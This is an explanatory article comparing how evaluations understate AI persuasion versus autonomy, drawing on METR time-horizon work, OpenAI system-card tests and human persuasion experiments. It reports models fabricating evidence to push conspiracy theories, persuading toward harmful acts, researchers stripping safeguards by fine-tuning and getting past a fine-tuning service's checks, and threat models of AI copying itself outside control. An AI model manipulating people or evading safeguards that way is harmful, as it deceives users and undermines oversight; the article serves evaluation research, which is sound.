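# Do tests understate AI persuasion more than AI autonomy?

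## What is an elicitation gap, and why compare persuasion with autonomy?

Companies and outside researchers test AI systems to find out what the systems can do, especially anything dangerous. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write text of their own, and can also operate a computer when connected to one. The abilities tested include persuasion, which means changing what people believe or do by talking to them, and autonomy, which means completing a long task without human help. People who forecast the risks from AI want to know which of the two will reach a dangerous level first, and they rely heavily on test scores to judge.

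A model's test score can understate what it can do. If the shortfall is larger for one ability than for the other, that ability will look weaker by comparison than it really is.

### How a score falls short

Suppose a cyclist can climb a certain hill in 20 minutes, but takes 26 when someone times her. She may have been holding back to ride with a slower friend, or she may have been pushing as hard as she could on half-flat tyres. Either way, the measured time is accurate for that ride but understates how fast she can climb.

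*Measured capability* is the score a model gets under one test procedure. *Latent capability* is the score the same model would get if it tried and were well equipped, within a stated budget of effort and compute. The *elicitation gap* is latent capability minus measured capability. Testers try to close this gap through *elicitation*, which means writing better prompts, fine-tuning the model (giving it a short extra round of training), connecting it to tools, or letting it compute for longer.

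The words "within a stated budget" matter because the elicitation gap may have no definite size without them. In a note on ways to score AI agents, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, treats a score as a function of the resources used, which can be money, time or tokens (the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes). If the score levels off early, one number describes the model well enough. If it keeps rising as testers use more resources, the model has one latent capability at $10 a task and another at $1,000, so the size of the gap depends on the budget.

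Testers can't observe latent capability directly. They can only try harder to elicit it and see whether the score goes up. An increase shows that the old score was too low, but if the score stays the same, the gap may be zero or the testers may not have found the right method.

Safety training can create a gap. Developers put most public models through it, and it makes a model refuse requests the developer considers harmful or soften its answers to them. A model asked to talk a stranger into a political position may decline, lay out both sides, or add heavy caveats. Its score then partly reflects its *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do when asked or left to itself, rather than only what it is able to do. A developer can get around this by testing a *helpful-only* version, one without trained refusals.

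A gap can also arise because the tester equips the model poorly. A language model on its own only produces text, so to fix a bug in a large program it needs a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Some scaffolds are much better than others. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wrote that good elicitation can make "a very large difference" to performance. They spent two to three engineer-weeks each on OpenAI's o1 and the original version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the other models with the same scaffolding and at most minor changes. They therefore describe their results as a reasonable lower bound.

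It can be hard to tell whether a model failed because of poor elicitation or because it lacked the ability. When Kwa and colleagues reviewed 32 failed runs by o1, they classed 16 as premature abandonment, meaning the model submitted nonsense or handed in an answer without checking it. A scaffold that forced a final check might have made some of those runs succeed, or o1 may simply have been unable to do the tasks, in which case there was no elicitation gap to close.

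Which of these numbers to use depends on what someone is worried about. Propensity matters a great deal for how a public chatbot affects its users now. But a developer can reverse safety training, and anyone with a copy of a model can try to train out its refusals. Latent capability is therefore the right measure for comparing which ability arrives first.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Studies of AI persuasion usually measure how much people's opinions shift. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the largest study of this kind, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation of two to ten turns, then rated the statements again. In the treatment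 group, the researchers had told the model to persuade the participant to adopt a stance chosen in advance. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The *persuasive effect* is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's. If the treatment group averages 62 and the control group averages 52, the effect is 10 points. People's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, and subtracting the control group's average removes that drift. The first rating shows who started out opposed. The researchers can also use it to fill in a value for people who dropped out halfway, as a check on their results.

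Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points across the conditions they tested, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after participants' conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

This measure is an average over a whole group, so a conversation in which the model avoids its assigned task lowers the average, just as a weak argument would. A low score could therefore come from a model that argues badly or from one that argues well but often declines to argue.

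It also measures stated opinion rather than action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies in which conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But across the models and strategies in those studies, effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with effects on behaviour. Prompts that told the model to pack in information were relatively more effective at changing attitudes, but not behaviour. So the model that shifts opinion most may not be the one that most often gets people to act, and most published figures on "persuasion" measure only the ability to shift stated opinion.

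### How METR measures autonomy

The best-known measure of AI autonomy is METR's *time horizon*, which Kwa and colleagues introduced. It is the length of task that an AI agent (a model plus its scaffold) completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

METR first collects tasks that a computer can score. The original set had 170, nearly all from software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four files, takes a person about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

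Next, METR times people doing the tasks. For most of the longer ones, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same working environment as the AI agents, records their screens, and pays bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as one hour long. When a task has no usable timing, METR relies on expert judgment. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians who re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that this applies to 29% of the current 228 tasks.

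*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of results, describes how the organisation tests agents. In the elicitation step, testers use a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on every task in the main set, look for runs in which it cheated, and check that it had enough tokens. Each run counts as a success or a failure.

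The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives a 50% chance of success, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, with β set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the curve predicts success on 73% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 27% at two-hour tasks and 12% at four-hour tasks. On real data, the horizon is about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's later model o3.

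A two-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are by how long they take people, and agents usually finish much faster. It doesn't mean the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

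The error bars are also wide. A METR (2026) note on the limits of the method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. It also reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button on a screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The published autonomy figures mostly measure autonomy at software work.

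The human timings also contain errors, in both directions. METR counts only successful attempts, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that it understates the length of the longest tasks, which would make models look weaker than they are. But the people it hires start each task without prior context, which could overstate task lengths and make models look stronger. On a handful of real jobs from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. These errors aren't an elicitation gap, since a better scaffold wouldn't change the human times, but they affect the same measure of autonomy.

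Persuasive effects are measured in points on a scale that stops at 100, and time horizons in minutes with no upper limit, so we can't say whether 9.4 points is more than 110 minutes. Equal multiples of a time horizon aren't equally difficult steps either. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of tasks for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbs steadily after that, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. We can still compare order, by checking whether one ability passes some meaningful mark before the other passes its own.

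### Why the order matters

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known prediction about the order. In a social media post on 25 October 2023, he said he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to strange outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page reproduces the post, which drew millions of views and press coverage, including Lee's (2023) *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

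The persuasion half of that forecast has held up well. In the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems beat world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament, even when the humans chose their issues, did research beforehand and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to charity. All the conversations were typed, however, and much of the AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. When the AI had to write at human pace and length, coached experts could match it. The other half of the forecast is harder to judge because Altman's post didn't define general intelligence, and a time horizon on software tasks is at best a partial proxy for it.

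If AI systems become persuasive before they become autonomous, a system that can persuade people but can't manage a long project would need people to act for it, or for whoever is running it. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that whoever controls the most persuasive models could gain a large advantage in shaping opinion, and that smaller groups could use cheap models to stir up unrest or run campaigns through fake accounts. This kind of harm is hard to monitor because people who change their minds rarely report it as an incident. It could also weaken the response to later dangers, because the voters and officials who would have to respond can themselves be persuaded. In an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman explained why he worries more about an AI system persuading people by accident than about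 a deliberate takeover.

If autonomy comes first, the dangers are more like the ones Kwa and colleagues list: AI systems that develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons on their own, or that copy themselves and adapt outside human control. Such a system acts through computers, so it will probably leave traces in access logs and bills for computing time. People would still judge those traces without a highly persuasive AI influencing them. But they might have little time, because an autonomous system can act without anyone's agreement.

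This argument is based on what each ability involves. No experiment supports it, and both abilities develop gradually. Still, it suggests that being wrong about which comes first would have serious consequences. A government that wrongly believed autonomy was ahead would spend its money on secure computing and log monitoring while harm from persuasion was already building up in ordinary conversations.

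So it matters whether the tests rank persuasion and autonomy in the right order. They may understate persuasion because safety training makes some models refuse to do it. They may also understate autonomy, since agents keep scoring higher as scaffolds improve and budgets grow, which means the earlier scores were too low. Both gaps make a model look weaker than it is, but knowing that both exist doesn't tell us which is larger, or whether the difference skews the comparison in a predictable direction. No published study seems to have estimated both gaps for the same models, so any answer has to be inferred from separate experiments.

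## Does safety training make models look less persuasive than they are?

Safety training makes some models look less persuasive than they are on some topics. On a 0 to 100 belief scale, the shortfall was too small to detect in OpenAI's GPT-4o but may exceed 30 points in its GPT-5.2. The main difference between the two models is how often they comply with a request to persuade.

Besides refusing, a safety-trained model may argue against the side it was assigned, or argue for that side but leave out its most effective material, such as invented evidence. The most direct way to measure the combined effect is to give the same test to a safety-trained version and a helpful-only version of one model and compare the scores.

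### OpenAI's paired tests

OpenAI published comparisons of this kind in 2024 and early 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities, then covered four kinds of risk: persuasion, model autonomy, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each new model's "system card", the safety report released with it, therefore included persuasion scores. OpenAI called its helpful-only versions "pre-mitigation" models.

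In one test, people read two short political messages by different models, as if on social media, and picked the more persuasive one. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) excludes the public, safety-trained version of o1 because it refused to write the messages. The helpful-only version won 47.1% of its match-ups with GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test. If OpenAI had counted refusals as losses, the public version would have scored close to zero, even though the helpful-only version did nearly as well as GPT-4o.

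OpenAI trained these refusals in on purpose. Its *o3-mini System Card* (2025) mentions a new refusal behaviour for political persuasion that OpenAI introduced with its o-series reasoning models. But both versions of o3-mini took part in the political writing test less than two months after the o1 card came out, and both lost to GPT-4o.

In another test, MakeMePay, the model being tested plays a con artist who has to manipulate someone into handing over money. GPT-4o plays the victim, who has just received $100 and been told to use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations per model and recorded how often the victim paid and how much.

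The results were mixed. The safety-trained o1 got a payment in 27% of games and the helpful-only o1 in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the safety-trained version took slightly less of the available money, 4% against 5%. For two smaller or earlier models, o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI reported that mitigations significantly reduced both how often the models were paid and how much money they took. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reports that mitigations reduced how often an early o1 model was paid from about 25% of games to around 11%.

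The helpful-only version of o3-mini got a payment in 79% of games but took only 9% of the available money, or about $11 per payment, so it was much better at getting the victim to pay something than at getting a lot. OpenAI reports that mitigations lowered both the number of payments and the amount.

I would be wrong to read these differences as pure measures of refusal.

The two versions of each model had different training, which could change their scores in other ways. The victim is also a language model, which may not fall for the same tricks as a person.

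MakeMeSay tests similar skills without provoking refusals. The model gets a secret codeword, such as "crate", and has to steer another player into saying it. The model loses if it says the word first or if the other player can guess the word afterwards. This takes covert manipulation, but the instructions describe playing a game, which OpenAI's policies don't forbid. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) leaves helpful-only models off the chart for this test "because the model does not refuse on this task". GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games, and the helpful-only o3-mini had won 73%.

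The wording of a task can determine whether safety training affects the score at all. A tester can avoid refusals by disguising persuasion as a game, but then the test measures something different, such as whether a model can get GPT-4o to say "crate" rather than whether it can change a voter's mind.

Refusals weren't confined to persuasion either: o1-preview lost points on some of OpenAI's autonomy tasks because it refused to do them.

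### How often models try to persuade

OpenAI's system cards mostly report final scores, which makes it hard to tell a refusal from a failed attempt. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures only whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. Its attempt rate is the share of conversations in which a model told to persuade tries to do so in the assigned direction.

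The researchers give the model a statement and tell it to persuade a user to believe it. GPT-4o plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. Another copy of GPT-4o judges whether each of the persuader's messages is an attempt to persuade, and a separate check identifies explicit refusals. Because the user is simulated, the researchers can include topics that would be unethical to try on people.

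The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. Two categories are harmless facts and harmless opinions, such as "cake is better than pie". The others are controversial opinions, conspiracy theories, statements that undermine human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as kidnapping.

Every model tried to persuade on all the harmless topics. On controversial opinions and on undermining human control, only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused at all. Those three and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also refused on some conspiracy theories. The models differed much more on plainly harmful acts:

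| Model | Response when told to persuade someone into harmful acts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | Tried on 93% to 100% of topics, depending on the type of harm |
| GPT-4o | Tried on 59 of 100 topics |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Kept trying across most types of harm |
| Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tried on around 30% of topics |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused on human trafficking, tried on over 15% of physical violence topics |
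| Qwen3-32B | Often replied without either persuading or refusing |
| o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B | Refused almost always |

The researchers then turned the same 100 harmful topics into requests for direct help. For example, they asked GPT-4o to help plan a mass killing rather than to persuade someone else to plan one. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests, though it had tried to persuade on 59 of the same topics. Its safety training evidently covered requests to help with a crime much better than requests to persuade someone to commit one.

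This means we can't assume that a model with strong refusals in other areas will also refuse to persuade. The attempt rate could also fall quickly once a developer notices the problem. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that, after they told Google about their results, the attempt rate on extreme topics was at least 50 percentage points lower in the latest version of Gemini 2.5 than in earlier versions. A change like that can greatly widen the elicitation gap without changing the model's underlying ability.

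The automated judge seems reliable enough for this purpose. It agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of messages, in a sample that excluded obvious refusals. Using four other judge models changed GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful acts by up to about 14 percentage points, but the rate always stayed above 50%.

A bigger limitation is that the judge gives only a yes or no on whether a model tried to persuade. Kowal and colleagues also had it grade how hard the model was trying on a 100-step scale, but it did no better than chance. A weak argument full of caveats can therefore count as an attempt, so even with a high attempt rate, safety training could still make models look less persuasive than they are by weakening their arguments. The headline rates also come from the first of ten rounds of conversation, and attempts became less common in later rounds as the discussions drifted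 off topic.

### The conspiracy experiments

To find out how much refusals lower a persuasion score, researchers need to measure how often the model tries to persuade and how much people's beliefs change in the same conversations. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures from four studies with 3,996 US adults.

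Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each to a model that argued for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages and averaged four or five. They then rated their belief again. In three of the studies, the researchers told the model to make the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence.

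One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o gave them fabricated evidence for this, their confidence rose to 99%. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims. This participant's confidence fell to 10%, and on average people ended up believing their theory less than they had at the start.

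These effects are before-and-after changes. The studies had no group without a persuasive conversation, because earlier experiments with the same set-up had found almost no change in such a group. The studies also deliberately used undecided participants. For both reasons, the effects aren't directly comparable with the 9.4-point average that Hackenburg and colleagues measured on political issues.

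The first two studies tested two versions of GPT-4o. In Study 1, 1,092 people talked to a version that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had fine-tuned to remove nearly all its safeguards. When this version argued for the conspiracy, belief rose by 13.6 points. In Study 2, 814 people talked to standard GPT-4o. When it did the same, belief rose by 11.9 points. Both versions tried to persuade in 97% of these conversations.

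The standard model and the version without safeguards differed by about 1.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 3.9). So safety training reduced GPT-4o's persuasive effect by at most about four points in this test, and possibly not at all. This comparison covers weaker arguments as well as refusals, because both would have lowered the standard model's average. Fact-checking rated 22.8% of the standard model's claims for the conspiracies as false, close to the 26.5% for the version without safeguards.

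The result calls for some caution because the researchers recruited the two groups separately. The version without safeguards also wrote less, about 820 words per conversation against roughly 1,250, and might have been more persuasive at the same length. But the result fits Kowal and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's safeguards rarely activate when someone asks it to persuade, so removing them changes little.

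Study 4 tested four newer models with their ordinary safeguards on 1,272 people. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to argue for the conspiracy:

| Model | Attempt rate | Average change in belief | Share of claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

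In conversations where GPT-5.2 was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory 62.5% of the time and refused another 15.6% of the time. People believed the theory less afterward.

Standard GPT-4o averaged +11.9, while GPT-5.2, a much newer model, averaged −14.0. GPT-5.2's score is negative because it persuaded people of the opposite of what the researchers had asked for, moving their beliefs by 14 points. A chart of persuasive ability based only on these averages would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models had lost the ability to persuade.

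How a study counts refusals also changes the comparisons within it. In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Among conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against a conspiracy theory had about three times as large an effect on what people would post as arguing for one. The ratio rose to 28 when Costello and colleagues included conversations where the model didn't comply.

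### Separating refusals from weaker arguments

If testers know how often a model tried, and what happened when it didn't, they can work out its effect when it did. The average effect is a weighted mean of the two kinds of conversation:

M = a · T + (1 − a) · N

Here M is the average change in belief across all conversations, a is the attempt rate, T is the average change when the model tries to persuade, and N is the average change when it doesn't.

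Study 3 provides the numbers. The researchers gave 818 people the standard GPT-4o again, but this time told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it was supposed to promote a conspiracy, it now tried in 85.2% of conversations. In many of the others it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief rose by 4.55 points on average across all the conversations, and fell by 14.4 points in those where the model didn't try. So:

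4.55 = 0.852 · T + 0.148 · (−14.4)

T = (4.55 + 2.13) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8

When GPT-4o did try, it raised belief by about 7.8 points. Costello and colleagues report that, in conversations where it complied, the truthful model kept 64% of the standard model's 11.9-point effect, which gives a similar figure of 7.6 points.

The instruction to be truthful therefore lowered the score through weaker arguments, which reduced it by about 4.1 points, from 11.9 to about 7.8, and through non-compliance, which reduced it by about another 3.3, to 4.55. By this arithmetic, non-compliance explains a little under half of the fall, although Costello and colleagues write that the instruction worked largely by increasing non-compliance. A model that tries every time can still score well below its ability if something stops it from using its most effective arguments.

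The model failed to comply in only 15% of conversations, but this cut its average persuasion score by about 42%. In those conversations, it moved people's beliefs 14.4 points opposite to the intended direction, which is 22 points worse than if it had complied. If the refusals had left beliefs unchanged, the average would have been 6.7 points.

This also means that testers can't fully correct for non-compliance by dividing the average by the attempt rate. That works only if failed attempts have no effect on belief. Here it gives 4.55 / 0.852, or about 5.3, which recovers less than a quarter of the loss from non-compliance.

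The 7.8 is an estimate that relies on the −14.4, which comes from only about 60 conversations and has a 95% confidence interval of −21.0 to −7.9. If the other numbers stay fixed, those limits put T between about 6.7 and 9.0. Study 3 also had no separate preregistration (a public analysis plan filed in advance), so Costello and colleagues label its results exploratory.

There may also be a selection effect. Some conspiracies are probably easier to argue for truthfully than others, and GPT-4o may have complied mostly on those. If so, making it argue truthfully for every conspiracy would bring the average below 7.8. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing only conversations in which the model would have complied with either instruction. In that comparison, arguing for the conspiracy was still about 3.1 points less effective than arguing against it, though the confidence interval only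 just excludes zero.

A truthfulness instruction differs from safety training, and GPT-4o would lie without one. But even without such an instruction, GPT-5.2 behaved similarly to GPT-4o with one, though its prompt allowed it to invent evidence. Whether the persuasion lost to truthfulness belongs in the elicitation gap depends on the threat. Someone running a disinformation campaign wouldn't tell the model to be accurate, so for that threat the relevant figure for GPT-4o is the 11.9 or 13.6 it achieved when free to lie.

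The same equation can't give a firm answer for GPT-5.2, because the published averages don't separate the conversations in which it tried from the rest. If it raises belief by 20 points when it tries, about the average for the other three models in Study 4, then its other conversations must have lowered belief by about 23 points. If its attempts have no effect, the other conversations must have lowered belief by about 18 points. Both figures are plausible, since the other three models lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when told to argue against a conspiracy.

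GPT-5.2's elicitation gap is about 34 points on the first assumption and 14 on the second. A model could score −14.0 whether it would be excellent at promoting conspiracies or useless at it without its safeguards. I suspect GPT-5.2 would be closer to excellent, since GPT-4o was about equally persuasive in both directions, but only a test of GPT-5.2 without its safeguards could settle this.

### What developers test now

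A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing a helpful-only version, as OpenAI did for o3-mini in January 2025. OpenAI rated that version a medium persuasion risk after trying custom training, scaffolds and prompts to bring out the model's abilities. It gave the safety-trained version the same rating to be cautious. OpenAI still described its results as a lower bound, partly because its tests with people didn't cover weeks or months of repeated conversations.

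That approach makes sense if safeguards are easy to remove, but the evidence for that is mixed. OpenAI also let outsiders attack a near-final o3-mini using only prompts, in a public contest that covered political persuasion, extremism, illicit advice and self-harm. The average attacker succeeded only 3.6% of the time. Fine-tuning worked far better. GPT-4o originally refused between 9% and 39% of harmful persuasion requests, depending on the type of harm. After Kowal and colleagues got past the checks on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and fine-tuned the model, it refused at most 2%.

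The GPT-4.5 system card of February 2025 again rated persuasion as medium. Later that year, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks, so its new models no longer need this rating before release. Google DeepMind runs evaluations for harmful manipulation. A public model's scores on tests like these would be hard to compare with OpenAI's older helpful-only results unless the developer also published how often the model attempted the task.

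Outside researchers usually have to work with public models. They can remove the safeguards themselves, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o, but Costello and colleagues tested all four of their 2026 models with the safeguards in place. Other researchers have given models extra training to make them more persuasive, but that addresses a lack of skill or practice more than a refusal to take part.

The other option is to choose topics on which models don't refuse, and many persuasion experiments do this unintentionally. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o tried to persuade in nearly all conversations about controversial opinions, the topics closest to the political issues in most large studies. Refusals therefore probably have little effect on GPT-4o's scores in those studies, but they could matter more for o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused on some controversial topics.

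GPT-5.2's attempt rate of 21.4% applies to promoting conspiracy theories, and the model may not refuse as often to argue about ordinary politics. About nine in ten of the conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' studies were rated false in fact-checking, and a model that won't promote a false claim may still argue for higher taxes or stricter immigration rules. Researchers would need to measure the attempt rate again for political opinions before correcting a score on them.

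## How much more persuasive do models become when testers try to bring it out?

A model that never refuses can still score below its ability if testers give it a poor prompt, limit it to one short message, or show people its first reply when its fifth would have been better. Hackenburg and colleagues measured several of these shortfalls in one set of experiments. The most effective methods each added about two to four points on the 0 to 100 scale. The most persuasive combinations reached 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across everything the researchers tested.

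### What each method adds

The researchers randomised which model each participant talked to, which persuasion strategy it followed, and whether it knew anything about the participant. That let them estimate separately what each feature contributed:

| Method | Effect without it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | +2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | +3.60 |
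| Information prompt instead of a basic prompt | 8.34 | +2.3 |
| Picking the best of several replies (open models) | 7.3 | +2.32 |
| Picking the best of several replies (developers' own models) | 9.8 | +0.63 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | +0.43 |

The written messages were 200 words long. A test in which people only read a message, like OpenAI's political writing test, would miss about a third of the effect the same model has in conversation.

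The models followed one of eight strategies. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt, which told it to present plenty of facts and evidence, worked best, raising the effect from the basic prompt's 8.34 points to 10.60. The next best strategy gained only 1.37 points over the basic prompt. Two strategies from research on human persuaders did significantly worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

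The information prompt seems to work by getting models to make more claims. It led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But automated fact-checking rated 62% of that model's claims as accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the others.

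The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers worked on the experiments, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they make more claims, and then turn to weaker material. That would limit how much a truthful model could gain by making more claims, but it might not limit a dishonest one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

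Personalisation added no more than one point in any version tested, much less than many people have feared. The researchers tried putting a participant's initial rating and written reasons into the prompt, and training models on data that included details such as age, education and party affiliation. Leaving personal data out of a test therefore probably doesn't understate persuasion by much, at least for a single conversation between strangers.

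### Picking the best of several replies

Persuasion post-training is extra training, or a way of selecting responses, meant to make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues began by fine-tuning open models (which anyone can download and modify) to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. This added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

They had more success with a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how persuasive each possible next reply in a conversation would be. They built it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved.

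During a test, the persuading model writes 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn. The reward model scores them all, and the participant sees only the one with the highest score. The persuading model itself doesn't change.

A standard statistical approximation shows what limits the gain:

gain per reply ≈ ρ · m · s

Here, s is the spread (standard deviation) in how persuasive the candidate replies are, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the replies' real persuasiveness. The number m is how many standard deviations above the average the best of the batch typically scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, m is about 1.6 for 12 candidates, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. Going from 12 candidates to 100 takes about eight times the computation but raises the gain by only about half.

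The method added 2.32 points with open models. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the reward model that chose Llama's replies was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the result still depended on access to a leading company's system.

The developers' own models gained much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would make s small and leave the reward model little to choose from. The gain was −0.08 points in the study with 12 candidates and +0.80 in the study with 20, but the two studies also used different models, so the extra candidates may not explain the improvement.

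Hackenburg and colleagues think their method could do better. The reward model only chose among replies written under the same strategy, and mixing strategies would give it more varied replies to choose from.

### All the methods together

To estimate the combined effect of AI model, prompt, personalisation and post-training, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict which combinations would shift opinion most. They then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, using only predictions for data held out of the training. The actual shift in these conversations averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

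The difference between 15.9 and the overall average of 9.4 overstates the elicitation gap for a leading model. The average includes conversations with weak models, one of which had only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so some of the difference comes from using a better model rather than from bringing out more of the same model's ability.

The most persuasive model without extra training was the March 2025 GPT-4o, which averaged 11.76 points across the strategies. The best combinations beat that by about 4 points, or roughly a third. The comparison is rough because the 500 conversations cover a different mix of issues and don't all use that model, but it gives some idea of how much a standard test can understate the persuasiveness of a leading model that complies with requests to persuade.

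### The same prompt can help one model and hurt another

The information prompt worked so well that later researchers adopted it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that it doesn't suit every model. They ran two experiments, with 19,145 participants in total, on whether to raise the US minimum wage to $15 and whether illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower in-state rate for college. They measured the change in the share of participants who took the model's side, so their percentages aren't comparable with points on the agreement scale.

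GPT-5 raised that share by 20.4 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade, but by only 11.0 with the information prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it by 17.4 points with the plain instruction and 20.3 with the information prompt. Claude looks clearly more persuasive when the two prompts are averaged, but the models are about equally persuasive when each gets the prompt that works better for it.

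Refusals can't explain these differences. Every model agreed to persuade in the first experiment, and the only exception in the second was a case where Claude discussed both sides.

The choice of prompt can also change the apparent trend. The first experiment, in August 2025, and the second, in November, used successive models from three companies. They differed in design. In the first, the models always argued one fixed side of each issue, while in the second they argued against whatever the participant already believed. But xAI's Grok 4 took part in both, so it can serve as a yardstick. The table shows how far each model was ahead of Grok 4, in percentage points, calculated from the published averages:

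| Older model, newer model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | +2.3, +10.0 | −2.9, −2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +3.7, +7.0 | +3.6, +6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 | +1.6, +5.5 | +2.6, −0.1 |

OpenAI's newer model looks much more persuasive than its older one with the plain prompt, but no more persuasive with the information prompt. The second experiment's estimates have standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points, so the table is weak evidence about whether models became more persuasive. But it does show that a tester who uses one prompt for every model can miss an improvement that another prompt would reveal.

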